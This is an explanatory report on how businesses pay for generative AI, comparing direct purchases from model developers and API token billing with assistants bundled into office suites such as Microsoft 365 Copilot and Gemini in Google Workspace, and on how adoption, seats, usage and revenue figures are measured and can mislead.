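# Who pays for advanced AI: business purchases of frontier models and of assistants bundled with office software

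## How businesses buy generative AI, and how the buying is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or other material on request. Most versions that businesses use run on large language models, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train and sell access to. The most capable models available at a given time are called frontier models.

Businesses buy generative AI in two main ways. In a direct purchase, a firm pays the company that built the model or chooses the model by name from a cloud provider. A firm can also get a bundled assistant, which comes with an office software suite or as a paid addition to one. The main examples are Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside programs such as Word and Excel, and Gemini in Google Workspace, which works inside Gmail and Google Docs. The two kinds of purchase are hard to compare because they leave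 different records and because published statistics variously count firms, licences, people and dollars.

### The routes into a firm

The two main ways to buy generative AI divide into several routes, and some AI use falls outside both. The table shows the usual pattern for each route, though practice varies widely with firm size.

| Route | Who usually decides | Whose budget pays | Record it leaves |
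|---|---|---|---|
| Seats from a model developer | A team leader for a few seats; IT and procurement for many | The department, or IT | Card payment or invoice, usually with a seat count |
| API use, billed by the token | Software engineers | Engineering, or the product that uses the model | Card payment or invoice from the developer, with token counts |
| The same models through a cloud provider | Engineers, under a contract that IT manages | The cloud budget | A line on the cloud invoice |
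| A paid assistant added to an office suite | IT, often with finance | The central software budget | A seat count on the suite vendor's invoice |
| An assistant included in the suite's price | IT, which can switch it on or off | The central software budget, with no separate line | No separate payment |
| AI inside other software | The department that uses the software | That department | A software invoice that may not mention AI |
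| Free or personal accounts | The individual worker | Nobody, or the worker | None, unless the worker claims the cost back |

A seat is a paid licence for one named worker, whether or not that worker uses it. Seats from a model developer give staff a business version of the developer's chat application, and are cheap enough for a manager to buy a few on a company card. Anthropic's Team plan costs $20 per user per month on annual billing, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the market research firm Sacra.

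The API is the interface through which a firm's own software sends requests to a model. The developer charges for API use by the token, a small unit of text that is often only part of a word. This is consumption billing, in which the customer pays for the amount of AI it uses rather than the number of licences it holds. The most detailed account of how this works in practice is *Managing AI Token Costs from Direct Model Provider APIs*, from the FinOps Foundation, a trade body for people who manage companies' cloud and software bills. Individual programmers often open API accounts with a credit card before the procurement department knows about them. The invoice breaks usage down by project, workspace or API key (the code that identifies the program making the request), but not by department or cost centre, so the finance team has to work out who spent the money.

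Token bills can also grow very large. The FinOps Foundation says output tokens, which the model writes, cost three to five times as much as input tokens, which it reads. A frontier model can cost 50 to 100 times as much per token as the smallest model from the same company. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, resend the whole history of the task at every step, and the customer pays for it each time.

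Sacra lists Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, a coding task that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 10,000 costs $1, of which 80 cents is for input and 20 cents for output. An engineer who starts 20 such tasks on each of 21 working days uses $420 of tokens a month, 21 times the price of the Team seat. *The Token Is the New Budget Line* (2026), an article from the market research company IDC, mentions an unnamed firm that rolled out a coding assistant and had used up its AI budget for the year by April.

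Contracts increasingly combine per-seat fees with charges for tokens used. According to Sacra, Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan charges a seat fee starting at $20 per month and bills all usage at API rates. With some coding tools, the firm pays the tool's maker for seats and usage; with others, it uses its own API key and the model developer bills it directly for usage. Because these customers also pay for usage, their seat counts are a poor guide to their spending.

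Firms can buy the same models through Amazon Bedrock, Azure AI Foundry or Google Vertex AI, often at similar prices. The FinOps Foundation considers this route easier to control, because the charges pass through accounts that the firm already labels by team. The purchase may also count towards the firm's spending commitment to the cloud provider. But to an outsider, the payment looks like any other payment to Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

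Two other arrangements make spending even harder to measure. Some firms use a router, a service that offers many models through one interface. If the router's owner sends a single bill, the customer's accounts may not show which developer's models it used. Other firms download an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone run a copy, and run it on machines they own or rent. They pay no token charges, so the cost appears in their accounts as computing time and engineers' salaries.

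Office suite vendors sell AI assistants either as a paid addition or as part of the suite. When the assistant is a paid addition, the IT department can buy seats for some or all of the staff from an existing supplier, under a contract it already renews. The vendor knows exactly how many seats it has sold. If the price of the suite includes the assistant, there is no separate purchase to count. The firm gets the assistant whether or not anyone wanted it, and although it may pay more for the suite than before, the invoice can't show how much of the money was for AI.

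Businesses buy AI inside accounting, design or customer-service software in much the same way. The software company chooses the model and pays for the tokens, and the business using the software has an ordinary software contract. Workers may not notice the AI, and the Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) warns that surveys can undercount it for that reason. Some of the money reaches the model developers, but their accounts show the software company as the customer and do not show the business using the software.

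Free and personal accounts are the hardest to trace. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses a survey run from November 2025 to January 2026. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function such as marketing or IT. The paper concludes that workers sometimes use AI when their firm has not formally adopted it. Managers call this "shadow AI" when they have not approved it. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, Allen accepts that shadow AI may be a problem for organisations but doubts that it explains much of the disagreement between surveys, since executives now also report high rates of adoption.

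### Who decides, and whose money it is

Survey results on who is in charge of AI depend heavily on who answers. In a survey by the consulting firm BCG, 72% of chief executives described themselves as the main decision maker on AI. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), by Info-Tech Research Group, which advises IT departments, found that accountability still lies mostly with chief information officers and chief technology officers. Gerut (2026), in *Companies are spending trillions on AI*, reported a survey by the consultancy Pearl Meyer in which only 34% of senior executives found it consistently clear who owns AI decisions.

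These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys are mostly about large, deliberate investments, and a good part of AI spending starts out small and unplanned. A chief executive may well decide the company's AI strategy but is unlikely to approve an engineer's API account or a team's first five seats.

IDC reports that only one in five chief executives has created a separate budget line for AI, while Creative Strategies' *The E/AI Index* found a dedicated AI budget at 69% of its respondents. The samples probably account for some of the gap, since two thirds of the Creative Strategies panel already had AI running in production. A department can also set money aside for AI without the chief executive creating a line for it. *The E/AI Index* also found that about 28 cents of each additional dollar for AI was new IT budget. The other 72 cents came from sources such as existing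 software budgets, outside IT services or slower hiring.

Technology departments control much of the money for AI. Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* found AI funding increasingly concentrated in central technology functions, and CIO Dive reported that 78% of the teams that manage cloud and AI bills report to the chief technology or information officer. Other departments pay as well. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million and found that departments spent an average of 12% of their own budgets on AI in 2025. Respondents at about 11% of organisations did not know what their function had spent. Surveys of AI spending therefore include some buyers who do not know the answer and others who know only their own department's share.

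### What the measures count

The paid adoption rate is the share of firms in a sample that pay anything for AI. Ramp, which provides company cards and bill-payment software, counts a firm as an adopter in any month in which it pays for an AI product or service, so a $20 subscription counts the same as a $2 million contract. JPMorganChase, in its research on small businesses, distinguishes an "adopter", which has paid for an AI service at least once, from a "user", which pays during the period being measured. If 30 of 100 businesses have ever paid and 12 are paying this month, adoption is 30% by the first definition and 12% by the second. The first figure can never fall if the sample stays the same. Both companies leave out free tools, and JPMorganChase also leaves out AI features within other software.

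Seat counts come from vendors and measure licences. Active users are the people who used a product within some period, and the choice of period can change the result greatly. Allen cites a US household survey from November 2025 in which 41% of workers used generative AI for work, about 35% had done so at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily. A vendor that reports "active users" without a period could mean any of these. Active users can be far fewer than seats if a firm buys licences that its staff don't use. They can also outnumber paid AI seats if an assistant is free or included in the office suite.

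Recognised revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules. If a customer pays $1,200 in January for a year's access, the seller recognises $100 a month. Sales through cloud providers can be booked in two ways. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for a developer's model and the provider keeps $20, the developer may book the full $100 as revenue and the $20 as a cost, or it may book only $80 as revenue, depending on its role in the sale. The first method makes revenue from the same sale 25% higher. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) cites this difference as a reason for caution when comparing developers' headline figures.

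Run-rate revenue scales revenue from a recent month or quarter up to a year. The usual method is to multiply the latest month by 12, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). Companies can use other methods. Willison (2026) also quotes a Reuters Breakingviews report, based on an unnamed source, that Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of consumption sales by 13, multiplies its monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the two.

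A fast-growing company's run-rate revenue is much higher than its recognised revenue. Suppose a developer has sales of $10 million in January, $20 million in February and so on, up to $120 million in December. Its recognised revenue for the year is $780 million, while its run-rate revenue at the end of December is $1.44 billion, or twelve times December's sales. Both figures are correct, but the run-rate will match the next year's revenue only if customers keep spending at December's pace, which consumption billing does not oblige them to do. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, said in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that Anthropic's revenue "looks repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

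Net revenue retention is what last year's customers spend now, as a percentage of what they spent then. Customers who arrived during the year are not counted. If a developer had two customers a year ago, each paying $10,000 a month, and one now pays $50,000 while the other has left, retention is $50,000 divided by $20,000, or 250%. A high figure is evidence that existing customers are spending more in total, but it can occur even when, as in this example, half of them have left.

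### Counting firms, workers or dollars

The simplest way to average across firms is to weight each one equally. In the United States, that average mostly reflects small businesses, because 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees and 57% have fewer than five, according to Allen's figures. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of the total but provide 56.2% of the jobs.

Weighting by employment counts each firm in proportion to its number of workers. In one Census Bureau survey, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but the employment-weighted rate was 32% because large firms adopt more often. The 32% is the share of workers employed at firms that used AI, not the share who used it themselves. A firm of 1,000 people in which ten use AI adds all 1,000 to the count, so Allen treats an employment-weighted rate as an upper bound on access to AI at work.

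Weighting by spending counts each firm in proportion to how much it spends. This shows where suppliers' revenue comes from, but a handful of heavy users can outweigh everybody else. Ramp has moved in this direction, announcing in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* that it would track spending per employee as well as adoption, because the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". The Census Bureau's figure is 18%, and some of the gap comes from Ramp's sample. Ramp acknowledges that its customers are larger than most US firms and tend to be fast-growing and technology-minded.

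### An example with ten firms

A small invented economy illustrates the effect of these choices. It has one large firm with 2,000 employees, nine small firms with ten employees each, and three AI suppliers. Alder, a model developer, sells seats for its chat application at $25 a month. Birch makes an office suite and sells an assistant for it at $20 a month. Cedar, also a model developer, sells only by the token.

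Six of the small firms each buy five Alder seats on a company card. A seventh, which writes software, spends $4,000 a month on Cedar's API. The eighth has an assistant included in the price of its office suite, which comes from a company other than Birch. The ninth firm's staff use free accounts. The large firm buys 1,500 Birch seats for its office staff. Its engineers also use Cedar's model through a cloud provider, at $90,000 a month.

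| Supplier | Firms paying | Employees at those firms | Seats held | Dollars per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 6 | 60 | 30 | 750 |
| Birch | 1 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| Cedar | 2 | 2,010 | 0 | 94,000 |

Alder has the most customers, at 60% of firms. Birch has sold the most seats, at 98% of the total. Cedar has sold no seats but receives 75% of the money, while Alder receives less than 1%. When firms are weighted by employment, Birch and Cedar each have a share of about 96%, because the large firm buys from both and employs most of the workers.

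The overall paid adoption rate is 80%, or 99% when firms are weighted by employment. Neither figure counts the eighth and ninth small firms as adopters, although their staff may use AI every day. If only 600 of the large firm's 1,500 seat holders open the Birch assistant in a given month, Birch still has far more active users than Alder could have with 30 seats. However, the large firm is then paying $50 per active user, compared with $20 per seat.

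The ranking by dollars also depends on the records. Cedar's largest sale appears on a cloud provider's invoice, so a researcher who sorted every payment in this economy by the company that received it would credit Cedar with only $4,000 a month and rank Birch first.

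## Microsoft 365 Copilot: an assistant sold as an addition to the office suite

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that businesses buy in addition to Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. It went on general sale to businesses in November 2023, and its list price is $30 per user per month. In 2026 Microsoft began publishing the number of paid seats. Sales have grown quickly, but the revenue from them and the number of seat holders who use the product are uncertain.

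### What the licence adds

The paid licence connects language models to a firm's own records. *AI in the Enterprise: How People Use M365 Copilot Chat* (Counts, Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that draws on the web and on the files, emails and meeting transcripts a firm keeps in Microsoft 365. A worker can ask questions in a separate chat window, open Copilot in a pane beside a Word document, or use it directly on content, for example to summarise an email thread in Outlook.

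Office subscribers who do not buy the licence can still use Copilot Chat, which Holmes and McLaughlin describe in *How Microsoft Escaped the AI Margin Squeeze; An FDE Boom* as a free set of ChatGPT-like features, with more advanced features charged by use. With the licence, Copilot can also work across company emails, meetings and related systems, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it*. For example, a lawyer could paste a contract into Copilot Chat and ask for a summary, but would need the licence to ask what the client has said about the contract in the past month's email.

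Copilot Chat has far more users than the paid product, so any figure for "Copilot users" depends heavily on whether it includes people who have only Chat. In January 2026 Microsoft said that there were "multiples more" business users with Chat but no paid seat than there were paid seats, according to *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026). Foley is a journalist at Directions on Microsoft, a firm that advises Microsoft's customers.

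Microsoft added many features to Copilot during 2026, but not all of them come with a seat. Cowork, on general release since June, carries out multi-step tasks and returns a finished result. In September Microsoft announced a single app with coding tools, always-on agents and full versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app, taking on Anthropic and OpenAI*. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) found that three of the features most publicised in November (Autopilot, Copilot Workspaces and Copilot Code) needed Microsoft's early access programme, an extra licence or both. Copilot Code was due for general release within weeks, according to Spataro (2026) in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*.

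### The seat count

Microsoft has given a total on three of its quarterly earnings calls. The January figure comes from Foley's article, and *Microsoft's Q3 FY26 Take-Aways* (Foley, 2026) gives the April one. On the July call, Microsoft (2026) announced that the total had passed 30 million.

| Earnings call | Paid Copilot seats | Added since the previous call | Share of 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 seats |
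|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2026 | 15 million | Not known | 3.3% |
| 29 April 2026 | 20 million | 5 million | 4.4% |
| 29 July 2026 | Over 30 million | Over 10 million | 6.7% |
| 28 October 2026 | No total given | Not known | Not known |

In October, Microsoft gave growth rates instead of a total (Millward 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). The July total was still the latest in early December.

The number of Microsoft 365 seats is growing too. *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) counts 446 million in autumn 2025. Microsoft reported 5% growth over the following year, which would bring the total to about 468 million, and *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) puts it at 470 million. The 30 million Copilot seats are 6.4% of that total. The total also includes cheaper licences for frontline workers, such as shop or hospital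 staff, many of whom spend little time in Word or Excel, so the share of office workers with a Copilot seat is probably higher.

Microsoft's examples are nearly all very large organisations. On the July call it named NHS England, which is rolling Copilot out to 505,000 staff, KPMG (more than 276,000), HSBC (200,000), and ten others that had each bought at least 60,000 seats. It also named EY, which has 400,000 seats of a larger package that includes Copilot. These 14 organisations account for about 2 million seats, under 7% of the total, even if the total already includes every seat they plan to roll out. Microsoft has disclosed much less about the customers with the other 28 million seats. It has said that the number of customers with more than 50,000 seats rose over eightfold in the year to October, but it has not published the number itself.

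Some analysts considered the January figure poor for a company with 450 million office seats to sell to. Greg DeMichillie, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, compared it with OpenAI's roughly 35 million paying users, most of them consumers, and concluded that Office "isn't much of an advantage" in getting people to pay for AI. The seat count then doubled in six months, which weakens his argument. But discounts may explain much of that growth. In April, Foley described substantial discounts on Copilot as the norm.

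### What the seats are worth

Microsoft does not publish revenue for Microsoft 365 Copilot. The simplest estimate multiplies the July seat count by the list price:

30 million seats × $30 a month × 12 months = $10.8 billion a year

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros did the same sum in January, with 15 million seats, and got $5.4 billion.

*Microsoft: Expect Capacity Constraints, CapEx Acceleration to Continue* (Foley, 2026) reported in July that many customers were getting discounts of 20% to 40% off the list price. A 20% discount on every seat would lower the monthly price to $24 and the estimate to $8.6 billion. A 40% discount would lower them to $18 and $6.5 billion. The discounts may not apply to every seat, however. If half the seats had a 30% discount and the rest sold at list price, the total would be about $9.2 billion.

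Small firms can pay even less. According to Digital Trends, the Business Standard suite costs $14 a month without Copilot and $23.50 with it, a difference of $9.50, so any such seats among the 30 million lower the average.

All these estimates are run-rates, and recognised revenue was lower because the seat count was still rising. If the count rose steadily from 20 million to 30 million during the spring quarter, it averaged 25 million. At list price, that is $2.25 billion for the quarter, compared with $2.7 billion for 30 million seats throughout.

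Even $10.8 billion would be about 3% of Microsoft's annual revenue of $331 billion and a minor part of its AI sales. TechTimes' *Azure Tops $100B, Copilot Paid Seats Jump to 30M* (2026) gives an annual run-rate of $37 billion for Microsoft's whole AI business in the previous quarter. Copilot had 20 million seats then, worth at most $7.2 billion a year, so at least four fifths of the AI total came from other products.

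Microsoft can also earn more from its office customers without selling them an assistant, by raising the price of the suite. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros calculated that an average increase of $2 a month on 450 million office seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, as much as selling Copilot for one in fifteen of those seats (30 million) at its list price of $30 a month. In July 2026, Microsoft raised the price of its Business Basic suite from $6 to $7 and the prices of several enterprise and frontline plans by between 5% and 33%, according to Digital Trends.

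### The E7 package

Microsoft 365 E7, a larger licence that includes Copilot, makes any revenue estimate less certain. It costs $99 per user per month and combines Copilot, the E5 enterprise suite, Entra (which controls who can sign in to what) and Agent 365 (which lets an IT department register and manage AI agents). It went on sale in May 2026, and by late July hundreds of enterprise customers had bought millions of seats. By October it had thousands of customers, according to the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), but Microsoft still described the seats only as "millions".

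On the July call, Microsoft announced the Copilot and E7 figures together but didn't say whether the 30 million Copilot seats include those in E7. If they do, someone estimating Copilot revenue has to judge how much of E7's $99 monthly price to count as payment for Copilot. If E7 accounts for 5 million of the seats, for example, those seats are worth $1.8 billion a year at $30 a month each, or $900 million at $15. If the 30 million don't include E7, the seat count is too low and the revenue estimate leaves out several million Copilot users.

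Not all E7 revenue is new, because a firm that already paid for E5 and Copilot separately can switch to E7. The switch adds E7 seats to Microsoft's figures but no new Copilot users.

An E7 seat is also weaker evidence of demand for Copilot than a $30 add-on, because a firm may buy the package mainly for its security features or its controls on agents.

### How many seat holders use Copilot

Microsoft's own figures suggest heavy use. In April its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that weekly engagement with Copilot had matched that of Outlook, according to ChatAI's *Microsoft Says Copilot Hits 20 Million Seats With Rising Usage*. In July he said it matched both Outlook and Teams, and that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year. In October he reported that daily users had risen nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year.

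None of these claims came with a number of users, and Microsoft has not explained what it means by engagement. Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026), a blog post published the day after the July call, repeats the comparison with Outlook and Teams. Footnotes give the method for some of the post's other figures. For one, Microsoft counted monthly users who had tried at least two Copilot features within 28 days, in June 2025 and again in June 2026. The footnote for the Outlook and Teams comparison cites only the earnings call.

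Reports in July also gave a much less flattering figure, that only 20% to 30% of people with a paid seat used Copilot in a given week. IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption* attributes this figure to a leaked memo by Jacob Andreou, who runs Copilot at Microsoft. It attributes to the same memo the finding that fewer than 4.5% of commercial Microsoft 365 seats had a paid Copilot licence. TechTimes also credits both numbers to the memo and says the technology site The Decoder was the first to report it.

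*Microsoft follows Anthropic and OpenAI into the AI super app race*, The Decoder's summary of an article in The Information about the memo, contains neither number. It covers the plan for a single app, the end of features such as Copilot Podcasts, and Andreou's remark that the app has to "earn the right to exist". In the same month, Digital Trends attributed the 20% to 30% figure to unnamed "enterprise surveys" and did not mention the memo.

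Anyone could have calculated the 4.5% figure without a leak by dividing 20 million seats by 450 million, since Microsoft had announced both numbers by April. Value The Markets' *Microsoft's Super App* (2026) had already published the figure in May. The weekly use figure has no such public basis, and none of the outlets that repeat it gives a sample or a date. It may be right, but it is weak evidence, and the reporting does not support calling it Microsoft's own measurement.

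*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a randomised trial by Microsoft researchers, is better documented. It followed workers at a range of firms over a year and gave Copilot licences to half of them at random. On average, 38% of those with a licence used it for work in a given week. Most firms excluded their highest-priority workers because the trial could not guarantee them a licence, so use among those workers may have been higher. The product has also changed a great deal since the trial.

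Other evidence also suggests that many early seats went unused. Holmes, in *Applied AI*, reported that Nadella and his deputies had warned of low use at large firms that were paying for Copilot, and that Microsoft was offering some big customers money for staff training. In January 2026, Microsoft reported that daily users had risen tenfold in a year while paid seats had risen 160%, which implies about 5.8 million seats in January 2025. If all daily users held paid seats, there were at most 15 million daily users in January 2026 and at most 1.5 million a year earlier, or about a quarter of the seats at that time. The real share was presumably lower.

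High engagement and low weekly use can both be true, depending on how Microsoft calculates engagement. For example, a firm might have 1,000 employees, each with a Copilot seat. In one week, 250 of them use Copilot and 950 use Outlook, with each person using the product on five days. Engagement averaged over each product's users is five days for both. Averaged over all 1,000 employees, it is 1.25 days for Copilot and 4.75 for Outlook. Microsoft's claim could therefore be accurate even if three quarters of the Copilot seats were unused that week.

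Timing could also explain some of the gap. The 20% to 30% figure was circulating before Microsoft announced its extra 10 million seats and before daily users rose over the summer. That rise is hard to interpret. By October Copilot was a single product for businesses and consumers, so some of the new daily users may not have had a paid seat. The number of seats had also grown, so the total could have risen even if existing users hadn't changed their habits.

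Microsoft said in July that the time customers take to reach "high usage" after deployment had fallen from months to days. It defines high usage as monthly use by more than 80% of the people at a customer who have access. That claim is harder to reconcile with weekly use as low as 20%, because a firm at that rate could reach 80% over four weeks only if a different fifth of the staff used Copilot each week. Firms that reach Microsoft's threshold must therefore nearly all have higher weekly use. Microsoft has not disclosed how many firms reach it, and many other customers could still have seats that are mostly unused.

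The accounts partly support the view that use is rising. In July Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said increased Copilot use was one reason for a slight fall in profit margins in the division that sells Office. A count of app users is less helpful, because much business use takes place inside other programs. In the randomised trial, people used Copilot most often in Teams. UC Today's *Copilot's Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* (2026) cites an estimate by the data firm Sensor Tower that the Copilot app had about 6 million daily users in February 2026, against 440 million for ChatGPT, but Microsoft still had separate consumer and business products then.

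My reading of this evidence would be too generous to either side if it settled on one number.

### What people use it for

The study by Counts and colleagues examines what people do with Copilot. The researchers, all at Microsoft, used about 5.5 million chat sessions. Their main sample for studying users' intentions was 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026. They used 5.3 million prompts from June to September 2025 to look for trends, and 105,000 whole conversations, also from February 2026, to see which kinds of work people were doing.

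GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified the conversations inside a closed system. No person read them, and the researchers saw only totals. To classify users' intentions, the model assigned one randomly chosen prompt from each conversation to a category such as seeking information or refining text, using up to three other prompts for context. For the work activities, it used a list of 332 kinds of work from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It classified the user's goal and Copilot's contribution separately because they often differ.

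Almost 60% of prompts were for seeking information or refining existing text, and editing text alone was close to a quarter of all use. Writing new material, programming help and analysis made up about 20%, while summaries, planning and meetings made up about 7%. A little over 2% of prompts were for casual conversation or entertainment. The researchers estimate that 82% to 89% of use was for work. They contrast this with 27% for ChatGPT, though that figure comes from a study of consumer accounts.

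The share of prompts seeking information fell by 5% over the summer of 2025. The researchers suggest that people may be shifting from using the chat window as a search engine to using it for writing and communication. They add that a falling share does not mean fewer searches, since other uses may have grown faster.

Copilot use was uneven across kinds of work. Microsoft's researchers compared conversations from a few heavy-using companies in banking, manufacturing and consulting with the work people in those industries do. In consulting, almost half of the usual work activities did not appear in the Copilot data. In banking, people used Copilot to check data quality less than the amount of such work would suggest. The researchers treat these gaps as room for growth, but they could equally be work for which Copilot is not much use, and the data are not enough to tell which.

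The study does not settle the dispute over unused seats. It counts conversations, so someone who never opens Copilot does not appear in it, while a heavy user can appear many times. It also mixes paying users with people who have only the free Copilot Chat. It leaves out education customers, data that must stay within the EU, and what people do directly inside documents and mailboxes, which is part of what the paid licence adds. The study is good evidence that people use Copilot's chat for office work, but it cannot show whether a $30 seat changes what people do.

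### Charging for use as well as seats

Microsoft is adding usage-based charges to its per-user fees. In April, Nadella told investors that any Microsoft business that charges per user "will become a per-user and usage business", as Foley reported. One reason is that heavier use raises Microsoft's computing costs but not the fee it collects for each user.

Microsoft first switched GitHub Copilot, its separate assistant for programmers, to usage-based pricing in June 2026. Hood said in July that growing use of GitHub Copilot had been reducing margins, and that they improved after the switch. Microsoft added usage-based billing to Cowork in July, and by the end of the month thousands of customers were paying for it that way. Customers spend credits according to the work done. The number of Copilot customers spending credits grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September, and from December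 1 usage-based billing is on by default for the small-business version.

Nadella expects per-seat and consumption payments to come from different budgets. IT departments typically pay for seats as standard equipment for everybody. In October he argued that consumption pricing lets other departments pay for particular agents from their own budgets, because they can connect the cost with the result. If he is right, Copilot will compete with direct purchases from model developers for those budgets, and a growing part of what firms spend on Copilot will not show up in the seat count.

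According to Millward, Hood expects employers of office workers to adopt consumption billing more slowly than employers of programmers did. Nadella said this is because people who buy coding tools are already used to paying by use. Office managers who have always bought software per user have to learn when the per-user license is enough and when extra credits are worth the money, and Microsoft has changed its sales methods partly to teach them this.

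Microsoft's published accounts do not yet separate Copilot sales to office workers from programmers' spending on GitHub Copilot credits. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results (2026) show commercial Microsoft 365 cloud revenue up 17% in the quarter to September. On the earnings call, Hood credited the better-than-expected result to GitHub Copilot, whose consumption she had discussed under Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, three months earlier. Microsoft had reorganised its reporting in September, and the revenue line that investors might use to follow Copilot sales to office workers now includes both.

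## Google Workspace: an assistant included in the price of the suite

Google used to sell Gemini, the AI assistant in Google Workspace, as an add-on to the suite, much as Microsoft sells Copilot. Since January 2025 it has included Gemini in the standard business plans and charged slightly more for them. Google has not published how many Workspace customers use the assistant or how much of what they pay is for it.

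### From paid addition to standard feature

Before January 2025, a firm that wanted Gemini in Google Workspace had to buy an add-on for each worker. The two main add-ons cost $20 and $30 per user per month, according to CRN's *Google Workspace Gemini AI Price Changes*. On 15 January 2025, Dischler, then Google's president of cloud applications, announced in *Google Workspace enables the future of AI-powered work for every business* (2025) that the Business and Enterprise plans would include Gemini. Google also stopped selling the add-ons.

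Dischler gave the example of the Business Standard plan, which had cost $12 per user per month, or $32 with the $20 Gemini add-on. The new price, with Gemini included, was $14. Firms that already paid for Gemini saved $18 per user per month, and the others paid $2 more.

New customers paid the new prices from 16 January 2025. Existing customers on monthly plans followed from 17 March, and those on annual or fixed-term contracts at their first renewal after that date. Google at first exempted customers with ten or fewer licences, then applied the new prices to them from 7 July. The IT firm iFeelTech lists Business Standard at the same $14 in 2026. It says the cheapest plan, Business Starter, includes Gemini in Gmail and a few prompts a day in the Gemini app, but no Gemini in Docs, Sheets (spreadsheets) or Meet (video calls).

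Few firms adopted AI in Workspace while it cost extra. Dischler said that Workspace had more than 10 million business customers and that more than 100,000 customers had embraced generative AI over the previous year, so the share was about 1%. Many enterprises had balked at paying extra for AI from software companies in general, according to Constellation Research's *Google Workspace drops Gemini add-on charge, raises business, enterprise plan prices* (2025).

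### What Google still sells separately

Thirteen months later, in February 2026, Google began selling an AI add-on for Workspace again, called AI Expanded Access (Google, 2026). It is for people who need more than the standard plans allow, for example to generate more images and videos or run more automated tasks. The Google reseller Suitebriar gives its list price as $20 per user per month on an annual commitment, the same as the cheaper of the old add-ons. Google had been giving customers higher limits on some features as a promotion, but from 1 March they had to buy the add-on to keep those limits.

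Google has stopped selling a larger add-on, AI Ultra Access, which cost about $250 per user per month according to iFeelTech. Redress Compliance's *Google has repackaged Workspace AI three times in fourteen months* (2026) reports that Google began removing it from customers' accounts on 7 July 2026 and moved them to AI Expanded Access unless they cancelled. Schools still buy AI as an add-on, much as businesses did before 2025. Google charges $20 per user per month for the education add-on, on an annual plan.

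Google's other main AI product for office workers is Gemini Enterprise, which it launched in October 2025 and sells separately from Workspace. It connects to a company's systems and lets employees build AI agents. Redress Compliance puts the price at $30 per seat for the Standard edition and $50 for Plus. It is closer to a direct purchase than to a bundled assistant. The name can be confusing because one of the add-ons that Google withdrew in 2025 was also called Gemini Enterprise (PYMNTS, *Google Makes AI Features Free to Workspace Subscribers*).

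Alphabet, Google's parent company, last gave a seat total for the new product on its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* in February 2026. By then it had sold more than 8 million paid seats, just over half of the 15 million that Microsoft had announced for Copilot a week earlier. Alphabet used other measures on later calls.

| Earnings call | What Alphabet disclosed about Gemini Enterprise |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | More than 8 million paid seats |
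| April 2026 | Paid monthly active users up 40% in a quarter |
| July 2026 | Nearly 90% of the Fortune 100 use it |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90% of the Fortune 100 use it; customers from a year earlier have more than quadrupled their spending |

These measures can't be used to update the seat total. Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported 40% growth in active users but not how many there were. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) did not say how many people used the product at each Fortune 100 company (the hundred largest US companies by revenue), so one with a small pilot could count the same as one with 100,000 seats.

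The spending figure also covers more than office workers. By April 2026, Google was using the name Gemini Enterprise for both an employee app and a platform for developers to build agents (Kurian, 2026, *Welcome to Google Cloud Next ‘26*). Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that the October comparison started with customers who used Gemini Enterprise in the third quarter of 2025. That quarter ended before the product went on sale, so the comparison presumably includes older products that Google has since brought under that name.

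### Why one price can earn more than two

Bundling, or selling two products for a single price, can raise a seller's revenue when customers disagree about which product is worth more. Suppose a company sells an office suite and an AI assistant to two firms, each with one worker. The table shows the most that each firm would pay per month.

| | Suite | Assistant | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
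| Firm A | $14 | $4 | $18 |
| Firm B | $8 | $10 | $18 |

If the company sells the products separately, the best price for the suite is $8. Both firms would buy it at that price, bringing in $16, whereas only Firm A would buy it at $14. The best price for the assistant is $10, which only Firm B would pay, because at $4 both firms would buy it but the company would receive only $8. The company can therefore earn at most $26 by selling the products separately.

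If the company instead sells the two together for $18, both firms buy the bundle and the company receives $36. The firms value each product differently, but both would pay $18 for the pair, so a single price can capture everything they are willing to pay.

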